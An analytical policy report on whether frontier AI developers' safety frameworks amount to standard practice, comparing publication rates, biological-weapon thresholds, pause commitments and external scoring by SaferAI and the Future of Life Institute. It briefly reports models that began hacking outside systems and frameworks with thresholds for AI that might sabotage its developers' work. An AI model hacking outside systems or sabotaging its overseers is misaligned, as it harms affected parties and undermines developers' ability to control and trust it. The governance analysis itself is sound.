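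There seems to be no published survey or interview study on whether legislators or their staff consider safety frameworks standard practice. The public remarks are a poor substitute because they may be made to support a political argument. Trump opposes new regulation, and, as Basu notes, he presented the accord as proof that an industry divided over safety could still govern itself. Saying there is "a lot of commonality" helps that argument whether or not he has a view on what each company does.

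Some officials who seem to think all developers are alike may simply not know how they differ. In a letter to the Senate on 16 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations said that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into whether companies were following best practices or even their own commitments. The groups were campaigning for mandatory audits, so they had a reason to stress this.

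A short survey could distinguish between these possibilities. Researchers could give committee staff the names of ten developers and ask which have published a framework, which of those frameworks could stop a release, and how sure the staff are of each answer. If most staff confidently credited all ten companies with the same policy, that would show they do take these commitments for standard practice. If most answered "don't know", they would need basic information more than they would need a mistaken belief corrected.

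### From "they all signed" to "they all do the same"

Whoever holds it, the belief rests on an argument with several steps. Written out in full, it looks like this:

1. The leading AI companies have signed the same pledge.
2. So most developers have published a safety framework.
3. These frameworks require comparable things.
4. The companies carry them out.
5. They keep to them when doing so costs something.
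6. So the commitments are standard practice, and having made them says little about any one company.

The signatures establish only the first step, and only for the companies that signed. Each of steps 2 to 5 could be false even if the steps before it were true. A false step may also point to a difference between developers. For example, if only some companies carry out their frameworks, an official can learn a lot by finding out which ones do. But if every company breaks its framework in the same way, the commitments are not standard practice and don't distinguish one developer from another.

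How officials view these commitments could affect the law as well as companies' reputations. Reuters reported that Senate negotiators have discussed making developers show that they take "reasonable" steps to prevent harm, and that it was unclear what would count as reasonable. Courts often treat an industry's usual practice as evidence of what is reasonable. If officials mistake a signed promise for usual practice, they may credit a company with precautions it has never taken.

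To find out whether most developers have published a framework, an official needs a list of developers that isn't based on their commitments. It could include every company that has trained a model using more than a set amount of computing power. The official can then look for a current, public policy from each one. Starting from the accord's signatories would bias the count, because that list would include Nvidia but omit Microsoft and Amazon.

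Comparing the frameworks takes closer reading. One method is to invent a test result and ask what each policy would require next. Suppose tests show that a model gives a novice substantial help with growing a dangerous pathogen. If one company must delay release until certain safeguards work, while another need only "consider appropriate measures", their policies are not comparable, even if both have a section on biological weapons. The same method works on the accord. Two companies could both say they had taken the third step, even if one showed its auditor the full records of a training run and published the findings, while the other gave its auditor a week with the finished model and published nothing.

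Useful evidence of whether companies carry out their policies would include dated test results, reports from auditors who can publish without the company's permission, and testimony from staff. The accord doesn't require companies to publish their audits, so the National Law Review warns that the public may have to take their word for the results. The dates set in December at least let officials ask each signatory, from January, who its auditor is, when the auditor started and what it can see. In February they can ask whether the board committee has met.

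The last fact is the hardest to establish, because it requires episodes in which keeping a commitment meant losing money, time or a lead over a rival, and in which outsiders can find out what the company chose. Two possible examples, both involving OpenAI, emerged on the day of the accord. According to Basu, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". To use either as evidence, an official would need to know which written commitment applied, if any, and what the company would have lost by following it. The delayed listing may have commercial reasons too. The official would also need similar episodes from other developers,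 because those that have never faced such a choice haven't shown whether they would put their policies before profits.

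## How many developers have published a safety framework?

Twelve of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul pledge had published a safety framework by December 2025, according to METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The share of all developers with a framework depends on who counts as a developer, because several companies with very capable models, such as China's DeepSeek and Alibaba, never signed the pledge and have published no framework.

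### The count and its date

Twelve developers had published a safety framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia, Magic, Canada's Cohere, South Korea's Naver and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. Six signatories had not published one: 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI in China, Mistral AI in France, Inflection AI in the United States, and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research body in Abu Dhabi.

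METR put IBM and Samsung in between. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices but hadn't published a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices such as phones. Counting both would raise the total to fourteen, but IBM's summary clearly isn't what the Seoul pledge asked for, and Samsung's document probably isn't either.

The total is lower if a framework must include thresholds, as the Seoul pledge specified. All twelve documents plausibly fit the broader description in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), but METR found no capability thresholds in those from Naver, Cohere and Nvidia. That leaves nine, so fewer than half of the signatories have published a framework by the stricter definition.

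Two other reviews reached the same number in late 2025. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least twelve companies with frameworks and said the number had more than doubled during the year. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also assessed twelve. This agreement slightly supports the count, though both reviews may have started from METR's list.

The number seems to have changed little since December 2025. The best later evidence is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which outside experts graded nine leading developers. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology. Using evidence up to 3 June, the index found frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, all of which METR had already counted. It found none from Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Zhipu (now called Z.ai).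 Twelve is therefore still the best estimate for late 2026, but the index does not cover the smaller signatories, and one of them could have published a framework since METR's count.

An official also needs to know which version is in force. METR now lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from 2026. Meta's Frontier AI Framework was at version 1.1 in July 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), and Meta has since moved to an "Advanced AI Scaling Framework". A briefing note from 2025 could therefore be out of date on almost everything in the two companies' frameworks, even though both companies still have one.

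### Who belongs in the count

The same twelve documents can give different impressions of how common frameworks are, depending on which companies are counted. The table gives the share of companies with a framework in several groups that an official might reasonably have in mind. The row with 24 companies adds four well-known Chinese developers that never signed the Seoul commitments. Two of them, Moonshot and the phone maker Xiaomi, are not among the Future of Life Institute's nine companies, so their absence from METR's list is the only basis for counting them as having published nothing.

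| Group | Companies with a framework | Share | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI | 5 of 5 | 100% | June 2026 |
| The nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index | 5 of 9 | 56% | June 2026 |
| The sixteen original Seoul signatories | 10 of 16 | 63% | December 2025 |
| All twenty Seoul signatories | 12 of 20 | 60% | December 2025 |
| The twenty signatories plus DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Xiaomi | 12 of 24 | 50% | December 2025 |
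| The seven Chinese developers among those 24 | 0 of 7 | 0% | December 2025 |

Even 50% is probably too high an estimate of the share of developers that have published a framework. Many companies besides these 24 train large models, and METR is much more likely to have noticed a company that has published a framework than one that hasn't.

Nationality accounts for much of the difference. Nine of the eleven American signatories have published a framework, compared with three of the six from countries other than the United States and China, and none of the three from China. But nationality can't be the whole explanation, since G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are both in Abu Dhabi and only G42 has published one.

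OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have safety frameworks, so merely having one doesn't distinguish them from each other. An American legislator who mostly meets these four companies will conclude that every developer has one. But having a framework does distinguish some leading developers from others when the comparison includes Mistral or DeepSeek.

The developers that matter most for safety are those whose models are capable enough, or nearly capable enough, to make severe harm possible, whether or not they signed a voluntary commitment. The Future of Life Institute's nine companies are the closest available approximation of this group, so "five of nine" is probably the most useful single answer. It is a rough answer because the institute chose the companies, and its list leaves out Microsoft and Amazon, which have frameworks, as well as Moonshot and Xiaomi.

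Anthropic has argued that transparency rules should apply only to the largest developers, because smaller companies' models carry a low risk of catastrophic harm and the rules would burden start-ups. Size is a sensible way to decide who should have to file documents, but it is a less useful guide to whom to worry about because of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Users can remove these models' refusals, and the developer can't monitor what they do or take the model back. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Mistral all release models this way. Meta and Nvidia have also released open-weight models, and both have safety frameworks. But an open-weight developer has to get its testing right before release, since it has few options afterwards.

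One argument for the narrow group is that open-weight models usually trail the best closed ones. By the time an open model could seriously help with a biological weapon, a larger company would probably have run into the same problem and published a warning. That is somewhat reassuring, but one company's warning doesn't oblige another to act, and any promise to act would normally be in the second company's own framework.

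A short list also makes practical sense, because a legislature has more power over some developers than others. New York can question OpenAI's executives under oath, but it can do much less about a model that a company trained in Hangzhou and put on the internet, apart from regulating local businesses that use it.

A law needs a definition that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of which developers are leading. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that California's law covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 floating-point operations (a hundred trillion trillion steps of arithmetic). Stricter duties apply to those that also have high revenue. The paper names OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI among the developers that California or EU law governs, and all four have published frameworks. The share of all legally covered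 developers that have published one is harder to work out, because developers often don't disclose how much computing power they used.

### Late and disputed publications

The Seoul pledge fell due on 10 February 2025, when the Paris summit opened. If twelve frameworks was more than double the number at the start of 2025, only about five companies had one in January. An early 2025 edition of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* already lists eleven, so about half of all the frameworks appeared close to the deadline. Some companies evidently published because of the pledge. Publication is therefore weaker evidence of initiative for these companies than for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had published before there was any deadline.

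xAI is the clearest case of a company that published late. On the day the pledge fell due, xAI (2025) released a draft that it expected to apply to "future models not currently in development". The draft therefore covered no model that xAI had released or was already building. It proposed several tests of dangerous knowledge, but in place of each threshold it had "X%" with an example figure, and xAI said it would set the real thresholds in a later version.

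xAI also planned to release that later version "within three months", which gave it until 10 May. It missed the date, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported from the findings of a watchdog group, The Midas Project. In the finished framework, dated 20 August, xAI (2025) did set some numerical limits. For example, it would deploy a system only if the system answered fewer than one in twenty of a set of restricted biology and chemistry questions. By then xAI had released another model, Grok 4.

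A delay of a little over three months isn't very long for a policy of this kind, and a rushed document might have been worse. The more serious problem is that the draft could be mistaken for a working framework. METR included xAI among the publishers in early 2025 and correctly labelled its document a draft, but anyone who only counted names would have credited xAI with a framework six months before it had one that applied to the models people were using.

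Nvidia was late too. METR listed it among the signatories without a framework in early 2025 and among the publishers by December.

Some critics dispute whether publishing a framework is enough to keep the promise. In February 2025 The Midas Project judged that most of the sixteen original signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not met every part of the promise, according to a press release in Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). Meta is on METR's list of publishers from around the same time, but the two findings are compatible because METR recorded whether a document existed, while The Midas Project compared it with the pledge.

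In a comment posted online that week, *Two more disclaimers from both policies that worry me*, someone who kept a tracker of the Seoul promises raised a related doubt. The commenter asked whether a policy fulfils the pledge if the company can abandon it when rivals do worse or when its commercial interests change. On a strict view, the number of companies that kept their Seoul promises could be well below twelve. That count would depend on a judgement about each document, and fair-minded readers could easily reach different totals.

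### Documents that companies wrote for the law

All twelve companies in METR's count had published a framework before California's requirement to do so took effect on 1 January 2026. Some may have been preparing for that law or for European rules. The EU's obligations for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, the same month xAI finished its framework, though the timing may be a coincidence. xAI has also signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to meeting those obligations.

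California's law led companies to write new documents or revise existing ones. Anthropic now has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to the Future of Life Institute, the new framework sets out how the company detects and reports incidents under Californian and EU law. xAI rewrote its existing framework. In a version dated 30 December, two days before the Californian deadline, xAI (2025) renamed the document and stated that it complied with the state's law. In the version of 30 June, xAI (2026) also adopted terms from the EU code.

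Evidence to mid-2026 suggests that legal deadlines have mostly led companies that already had a safety framework to publish more documents. Mistral, which is subject to EU law and has signed the EU code, had still not published a framework in June.

### What it means when a company has published nothing

A company can test its models carefully without publishing a safety framework. Before OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, it had tested GPT-4 for dangerous abilities and described the tests to the Senate, but it had not stated publicly what it would do about a bad result.

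Some companies without a published framework show signs of similar work. The Future of Life Institute credits Alibaba with a safety strategy that involves both its model team and its security team, and Z.ai with some meaningful arrangements for responding to incidents. Z.ai also answered the institute's survey on safety practices, while xAI, which has a published framework, did not. The institute's reviewers gave Z.ai an overall score of 0.88, Alibaba 0.87 and xAI 0.65, on a scale where an A is worth 4. All three scores are poor and the gaps are small, but they suggest that a company with a framework isn't always more careful than one without.

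Mistral may have an internal policy as well. The EU code asks signatories to define tiers of risk based on what their models can do, so a signatory should have something in writing if its models are powerful enough for that part of the code to apply. The institute still ranked Mistral last of the nine and said its leaders consistently play down the most severe risks.

Not publishing a framework still matters, particularly when a company has promised to publish one. Mistral and Z.ai made that promise in Seoul and had not kept it sixteen months after the deadline, while DeepSeek and Alibaba made no such promise there. Whatever Mistral and Z.ai do internally, this is direct evidence of how reliable their public promises are. Legislators also can't hold any company to a policy that nobody outside it has read. If a company says it has an internal policy, a committee could ask to see it in confidence,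 which would at least distinguish companies that already have one from those that don't.

### Why Chinese rules complicate the comparison

The "0 of 7" result may not mean that Chinese developers care less about severe risks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) warned against reading its own failing grades for Zhipu and DeepSeek that way, because it scored companies on self-governance and information sharing, which it considered far less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. China also already regulated advanced AI, while the United States and Britain had no comparable law for frontier models at the time, so Chinese companies had less need for policies of their own.

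Chinese companies have also made voluntary safety commitments, which a count based on the Seoul signatures misses. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, an article from the Carnegie think tank cited in METR's early 2025 index, describes a Chinese set of commitments that mirrors the Seoul pledge.

Chinese regulation only partly fills the gap, because much of it addresses different harms. Rules from 2023 require companies that offer generative AI to remove unlawful content, retrain the model where necessary, and report the matter to the authorities. Separate rules on synthetic media impose similar duties. The government has also issued non-binding guidance that encourages developers to share information about a broader range of risks. By 2026 the institute's reviewers had become less forgiving and urged Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek to move beyond "passive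 deference to regulation".

Both editions are partly right. China's rules are a good reason not to assume that a Chinese developer without an American-style safety framework is careless, since it may be putting its effort into satisfying a regulator that doesn't require one. But a developer could remove all unlawful content and report every incident on time without ever testing whether its model can help a novice grow a dangerous pathogen.

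## Do the published frameworks commit companies to comparable things?

The published frameworks cover similar topics but don't commit companies to comparable things. Anthropic and OpenAI describe the danger of biological weapons in much the same terms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) bars the company from releasing a model that poses this danger until its safeguards are good enough. In the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic promises to keep up the protections it already has, but outside some scenarios that depend on competitors, it doesn't promise to hold a model back if those protections fall short.

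Two frameworks are comparable, in the sense that matters to a legislator, if they pass five tests:

- They cover the same risks.
- Similar test results trigger stronger protections.
- The protections themselves are similar.
- The consequences are similar if the protections aren't ready, such as a delayed release.
- Outsiders have a similar chance to check the company's work.

### What the frameworks share

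METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* gives the best overview of the similarities. According to METR, most of the frameworks deal with

- thresholds for dangerous abilities;
- security for the model's weights;
- safeguards against misuse of a released model;
- conditions for halting a release or further development;
- tests that bring out everything a model can do, and when to run them;
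- who is accountable for carrying out the policy;
- how the company will update it.

Safety frameworks didn't exist before September 2023, and they already share many headings, but companies write very different things under them, including about when to test. In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI scored all twelve published frameworks. They gave Anthropic's 2025 policy full marks for tying its tests both to the calendar and to increases in computing power. Naver promised to test every three months or whenever performance rose sixfold. Seven of the twelve companies committed to no regular schedule.

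### Five frameworks on biological weapons

Biological weapons are the fairest subject for a closer comparison, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all cover them. The table's rows for Anthropic and OpenAI follow the companies' own texts. The other three rows rely on summaries by SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute. "(2025)" marks a detail from a version of a framework that the company has since updated. The xAI row describes the framework of August 2025, which xAI has replaced twice. A dash marks an open question, so the company may still have a rule.

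| Company and version | Trigger | Safeguard | Who decides | If the safeguard isn't ready | Who outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 8 July 2026 | The model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain such weapons and use them | Protections at least as robust as its existing level 3, including classifiers | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | No fixed stop; Anthropic reports notable changes and would "strongly consider" a pause | A yearly review of whether it followed its procedures; a review of the risk assessment only in some cases |
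| OpenAI, 15 April 2025 | The model gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, to create a known threat | Security and misuse safeguards that meet OpenAI's "High" standard | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal group and overseen by a board committee | No release outside the company | Outside testers, if OpenAI thinks a release warrants them and they are available |
| Google DeepMind, 17 April 2026 | The model reaches a "Critical Capability Level" on a path to severe harm; exact biological wording: — | Security matched to a published scale; possible measures against misuse (2025) | Unclear | — | No audit mechanism |
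| Meta, 7 April 2026 | Releasing the model could substantially contribute to a scenario with a catastrophic outcome | Measures that reduce the risk to "moderate" (2025) | A leadership team (2025) | Stop development at the higher, "Critical" level (2025) | Outside experts "where relevant"; no audit mechanism |
| xAI, 20 August 2025 | A request for detailed help with any of five steps towards a weapon | Refusals that let through fewer than one in twenty restricted questions | No defined authority | xAI "may" temporarily shut the system down | Possibly outside reviewers; no promised audit |

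Under these rules, if a model gave a novice substantial help with growing a dangerous pathogen, as in the invented test result described earlier, OpenAI's staff would report the result to its Safety Advisory Group. If the group found that the model had crossed the threshold, OpenAI would have to put safeguards in place before releasing it, and the group would advise on whether they were sufficient. OpenAI's leadership would make the final decision and could reject the advice.

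Anthropic would apply the classifiers and security it already uses for such models, and would have to explain in its Risk Report why the benefits justified the remaining risk. Meta would have to decide whether the help could contribute substantially to one of the three biological and chemical outcomes in its framework. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could stop the release without the executives' agreement.

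xAI's limit works differently from a capability threshold, because it counts how often the finished system answers restricted questions. A model with a great deal of dangerous knowledge would pass if it reliably refused to share it. This is a reasonable test of the refusals, but it doesn't measure what a thief could do with the weights after removing them.

### How the promises differ

Among the risks they cover, companies probably differ most on hacking. OpenAI has two thresholds for it, while Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has none. Anthropic's policy does have thresholds for AI systems that might sabotage their developers' work and for systems that can automate research. Google DeepMind covers harmful manipulation. OpenAI covered it too, under the name persuasion, but dropped it in 2025, saying it didn't fit the company's definition of severe harm. Cohere excludes nuclear and radiological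 weapons because it considers research on their likelihood too immature.

A legislator who compared only these voluntary frameworks would miss some of what the companies have written. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets Californian and European requirements. The document has risk tiers for manipulation and loss of control as well as for hacking and weapons. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

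Companies also differ on how bad an outcome must be for their frameworks to cover it. xAI's 2025 framework covers events that kill more than a hundred people or do over $1 billion of damage. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so an attack that used a model to kill 500 people would be well above xAI's threshold but below OpenAI's. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy addresses still larger disasters, such as threats to human existence, though its separate compliance framework starts at more than 50 deaths. xAI's framework leaves so much open about who must act and when that its relatively low threshold doesn't make it the most careful of the three.

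The biological triggers at Anthropic and OpenAI are similar enough that the same result would probably set off both. But "significantly help" and "meaningful" assistance are open to interpretation, and whether a model meets either standard can depend on what it is compared with. OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Anthropic's earlier policy used the online resources of 2023, which already included capable chatbots, so a new model would have to add more to count as significant help.

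Meta's higher threshold has a different problem, because one way for a model to cross it is to "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario if released. If a rival's model could already enable that scenario, Meta's model wouldn't meet this criterion, even if releasing it made an attack easier.

The triggers differ most clearly on AI that speeds up AI research, where both companies give numbers. Anthropic's threshold can apply if progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold can apply if a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it would have in 2024, and that pace lasts several months. Both companies also have alternative triggers based on what a model can do, so Anthropic's threshold wouldn't necessarily apply first. But OpenAI's consequence is stricter, because it must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's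 plan once its threshold applies is mainly security projects, better monitoring and a Risk Report with outside review.

The two companies differ in the same way on the most dangerous biological abilities. If a model could help experts create a highly dangerous new pathogen, OpenAI would have to halt development here too. Anthropic would extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more uses of the model and share policy recommendations with governments. It thinks the whole industry should have security that even well-resourced attackers would struggle to defeat, but it doesn't promise to meet that standard alone.

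Anthropic is more specific than OpenAI about what safeguards it will keep in place. Its classifiers must stay at least as robust as the first ones it introduced. OpenAI describes several ways to argue that a release is safe. It might show that users can't get around the model's refusals, that monitors catch abusers in time, or that only trusted people have access. It gives detailed examples but warns readers not to treat them as a checklist. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of this version, objects that the sections on safeguards don't specify how sure OpenAI has to be that the safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

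The frameworks differ even more on security against theft. In SaferAI's study, Amazon scored 74% for its security measures, which fill nearly three pages and include specific encryption standards. OpenAI and Anthropic each scored 40% and Meta 10%. xAI scored 0% because it said only that it had appropriate security standards. Amazon runs a large cloud business and may have had more of this material ready to publish, but a reader can't tell from xAI's sentence what protects its models.

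Few companies make a firm promise to stop if their safeguards aren't ready. In the study, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI each scored 50% on this, and the other eight companies scored 25% or less. Several companies have since loosened their promises to pause.

Legislators are most likely to misread a framework on the subject of outside checks. Anthropic's rules for external review are unusually detailed. Reviewers cannot have a financial stake in the company, the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them, and they see the Risk Report with almost nothing removed. But this review is compulsory only if the report both covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and leaves important information out of its public version. A model that crossed only the biological threshold wouldn't require a review unless the trust asked for one. A separate yearly outside review covers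 every model, but it checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were right.

G42 promised yearly external audits of its compliance with its framework. OpenAI decides for itself whether a release needs outside testers, and Google DeepMind mentions outside expertise without promising an audit.

### Scoring twelve frameworks

SaferAI's study scores differences like these. Its researchers derived 65 criteria for a good framework from established practice in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance, then applied each one to twelve companies, making 780 judgements. Scores run from 0%, for a topic the framework doesn't mention, to 100%, for an exemplary treatment. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than tentative wording such as "we may consider".

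One criterion asks whether a company says how much risk it will accept, in terms of both how bad an outcome would be and how likely. OpenAI got 10% because it defines severe harm in deaths and dollars but doesn't say what chance of such harm it would tolerate. No company did better. The researchers weighted the criteria by importance and grouped them into four areas, which count equally towards the total:

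- risk identification, or how a company finds and describes the dangers;
- risk analysis and evaluation, which covers thresholds and the amount of risk it accepts;
- risk treatment, mainly safeguards and monitoring;
- risk governance, including who decides, who can object and who audits.

Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, G42 at 24%, Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%. Microsoft and Amazon each scored 18%, xAI and Nvidia each 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The median was 18%.

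Governance is the strongest area when judged by best practice. A company that copied the highest-scoring provision on every governance criterion would score 75%, but the median company scored only 20%. The researchers consider risk analysis and evaluation the weakest area, because a company that copied all the best provisions there would still score only 39%. No company scored above 10% on finding kinds of risk that nobody has identified yet, and all twelve scored zero on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators publish.

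A company that copied the best provisions from the twelve frameworks would score 54% across all four areas. If the frameworks all made the same promises, this combined score would equal each company's own, but it is 20 points above Anthropic's and three times the median. Part of the gap may be an artefact, because picking the highest of twelve scores also picks up any that were too generous. But many differences are too large for generous scoring to explain. For example, G42 scored 90% for having a management committee on AI risk, while nine other companies scored zero.

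The scores are for the frameworks of 2025, and most of the leading ones have since changed. The study assessed the Anthropic policy that took effect in May 2025, in which the company still promised not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic announced a replacement in February 2026, and Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have also updated their frameworks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was unchanged in early June 2026. The company was still applying the framework in August, when it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking abilities in a coming model.

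A new assessment could raise or lower Anthropic's score. The company would probably lose points for its weaker promise to stop. But it should no longer get zero for non-interference, because its new policy lets external reviewers publish criticism of the company as long as they don't disclose confidential information.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index covers much more than the text of frameworks. Its 37 indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute's staff gathered public evidence on nine companies and sent each a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts, including computer scientists such as Stuart Russell and governance specialists such as Robert Trager, then gave letter grades. Reviewers graded only the domains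 they knew about, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each domain and then averaged the domain grades.

The table sets the index's grades beside the SaferAI scores.

| Company | SaferAI score for its 2025 framework | Index grade for safety frameworks | Overall index grade and score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ (2.66) |
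| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | No framework | D- | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | No framework | D- | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | 16% | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | No framework | F | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | No framework | F | F (0.33) |

The index's text gives OpenAI a C+ overall, but the C in its table fits the score better, since a C+ is worth 2.3.

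The reviewers thought Anthropic's framework the most detailed, with clear definitions, tiers of risk and an officer responsible for implementing it. They criticised OpenAI for letting its leadership override the Safety Advisory Group. They gave credit to Google DeepMind for matching its security to levels defined by the research organisation RAND, and to Meta for working out how specific harms could happen. One criticism of Meta is that its provisions on chemical and biological risks are inadequate, so the biological table may make its framework look stronger than it is.

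xAI's D is only one step above the grades of Z.ai and Alibaba, which have published no framework. Those two got a little credit for having dedicated safety teams and for signing general commitments. The reviewers found that nothing in xAI's framework connects crossing a threshold to a decision about release, which makes the thresholds "effectively non-binding". On this view, publishing a framework had earned xAI very little.

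### How far to trust the scores

Both assessments depend on what the assessors chose to count. The SaferAI study publishes its scores for each area, so readers can test how much that choice matters. Leaving out governance and averaging the other three areas would put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic, by 33% to 29%, and drop G42 from third place to fifth, behind Meta and Google DeepMind. But OpenAI scored higher than Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in all four areas, so no weighting of the areas could put it behind any of them.

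G42's result needs particular caution because SaferAI, as it discloses, helped write G42's framework. SaferAI's involvement may have produced a better framework or one that suits its own criteria, and readers can't tell which from the score.

The index is harder to check because the individual reviewers' grades are confidential. A C could reflect broad agreement or an average of very different opinions. SaferAI publishes a quotation and a reason for each of its 780 judgements, so readers can dispute them. SaferAI's finding that no company sets a measurable limit for its safeguards against misuse seems to conflict with xAI's limit of one restricted question in twenty.

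The institute's advocacy is also a reasonable concern, because the institute chose the companies, indicators and reviewers. At least one reviewer, Sneha Revanur, leads an organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe, and another records whether the company answered the institute's own survey. A company could have good reasons to do neither. But both indicators count towards information sharing, so they affect the overall grade but not the safety frameworks grade, which is better for comparing policies.

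Both assessments also rely heavily on what companies choose to publish. A careful company may publish a short, vague framework because its lawyers are cautious, and a careless one can copy the best paragraphs from its rivals. SaferAI scored only the commitments in the frameworks, so a company could score well for having thresholds that are much too high to catch a dangerous model, or for hiring auditors who don't know enough to find anything. This is acceptable in a study of commitments, but it makes Anthropic's score of 34% a poor summary of how safe the company is.

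It may be unfair to hold AI companies to the standards of nuclear power and aviation. Those industries developed their methods over decades, often after accidents, and their engineers can estimate how often a valve or an engine will fail. Nobody has a comparable way to calculate the chance that a chatbot will help someone start an epidemic, so a framework could score badly on stating acceptable probabilities because the science doesn't exist yet. SaferAI accepts this and calls its criteria "aspirational".

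The comparison is much fairer for governance. A company doesn't need new science to appoint a senior risk officer or to have its internal auditors check whether staff follow the policy. It is also reasonable to expect internal auditing from developers that warn of disasters on the scale of a pandemic. Eight of the twelve companies scored zero for a risk officer, and seven scored zero for internal audit.

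### Where the two rankings agree

Five companies with published frameworks appear in both assessments. Both rank Anthropic first, OpenAI second and xAI last. They differ only on third and fourth place, with Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind in SaferAI's assessment and slightly behind it in the index. SaferAI explains that Meta's text was more explicit about how harms could arise and about monitoring released models, while Google DeepMind used more optional wording. Assessments that also count research and published test results tend to rank Google DeepMind higher.

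The two rankings aren't independent, which weakens their agreement as evidence. The institute used SaferAI's indicators for its safety-framework grades and drew on evidence that SaferAI supplied. But its reviewers made their own judgements and read newer texts for most of the companies, so the agreement is still some evidence. A legislator can fairly say that Anthropic and OpenAI have written more detailed frameworks than xAI had by mid-2025. Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI in SaferAI's scores is too small to be meaningful.

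## Do companies do what they said they would?

The most thorough study of this question found public evidence that sixteen companies had done, on average, about half of what they promised the White House. The leading developers did better. Several disputes have also arisen over particular models, and in most of them the company and its critics disagree more about what the promise meant than about what the company did.

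### Scoring the White House pledge

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores the fifteen companies that signed the pledge in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. It uses the pledge's wording to divide the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For example, the promise on research into harms to society mentions empowering trust and safety teams, advancing safety research, advancing privacy and protecting children, so it became four indicators.

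A company scored one on an indicator if its own public documents contained enough evidence that it had done what the indicator described, and zero otherwise. The researchers ignored leaks, journalism and outside analysis. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

| Signed | Scores | Average |
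|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% | 69.0% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Cohere 43%, Palantir 37%, Scale AI 37%, Stability AI 37%, Adobe 37% or 50% | 44.6% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% | – |

The overall average in the published results is 53.3%, although the figures in the abstracts of different versions range from 52% to 54%. The table shows two scores for Adobe because the paper lists it at 36.7%, but the paper's averages are consistent only with a score of 50%.

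The earlier signatories did much better, but signing early may not be the reason. Without Inflection, the July 2023 group consists of the six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI. These six averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. The six are also large developers, for whom the pledge makes more sense. Wang and colleagues point out that a promise to protect unreleased model weights means little to a company that mostly builds products on other companies' models.

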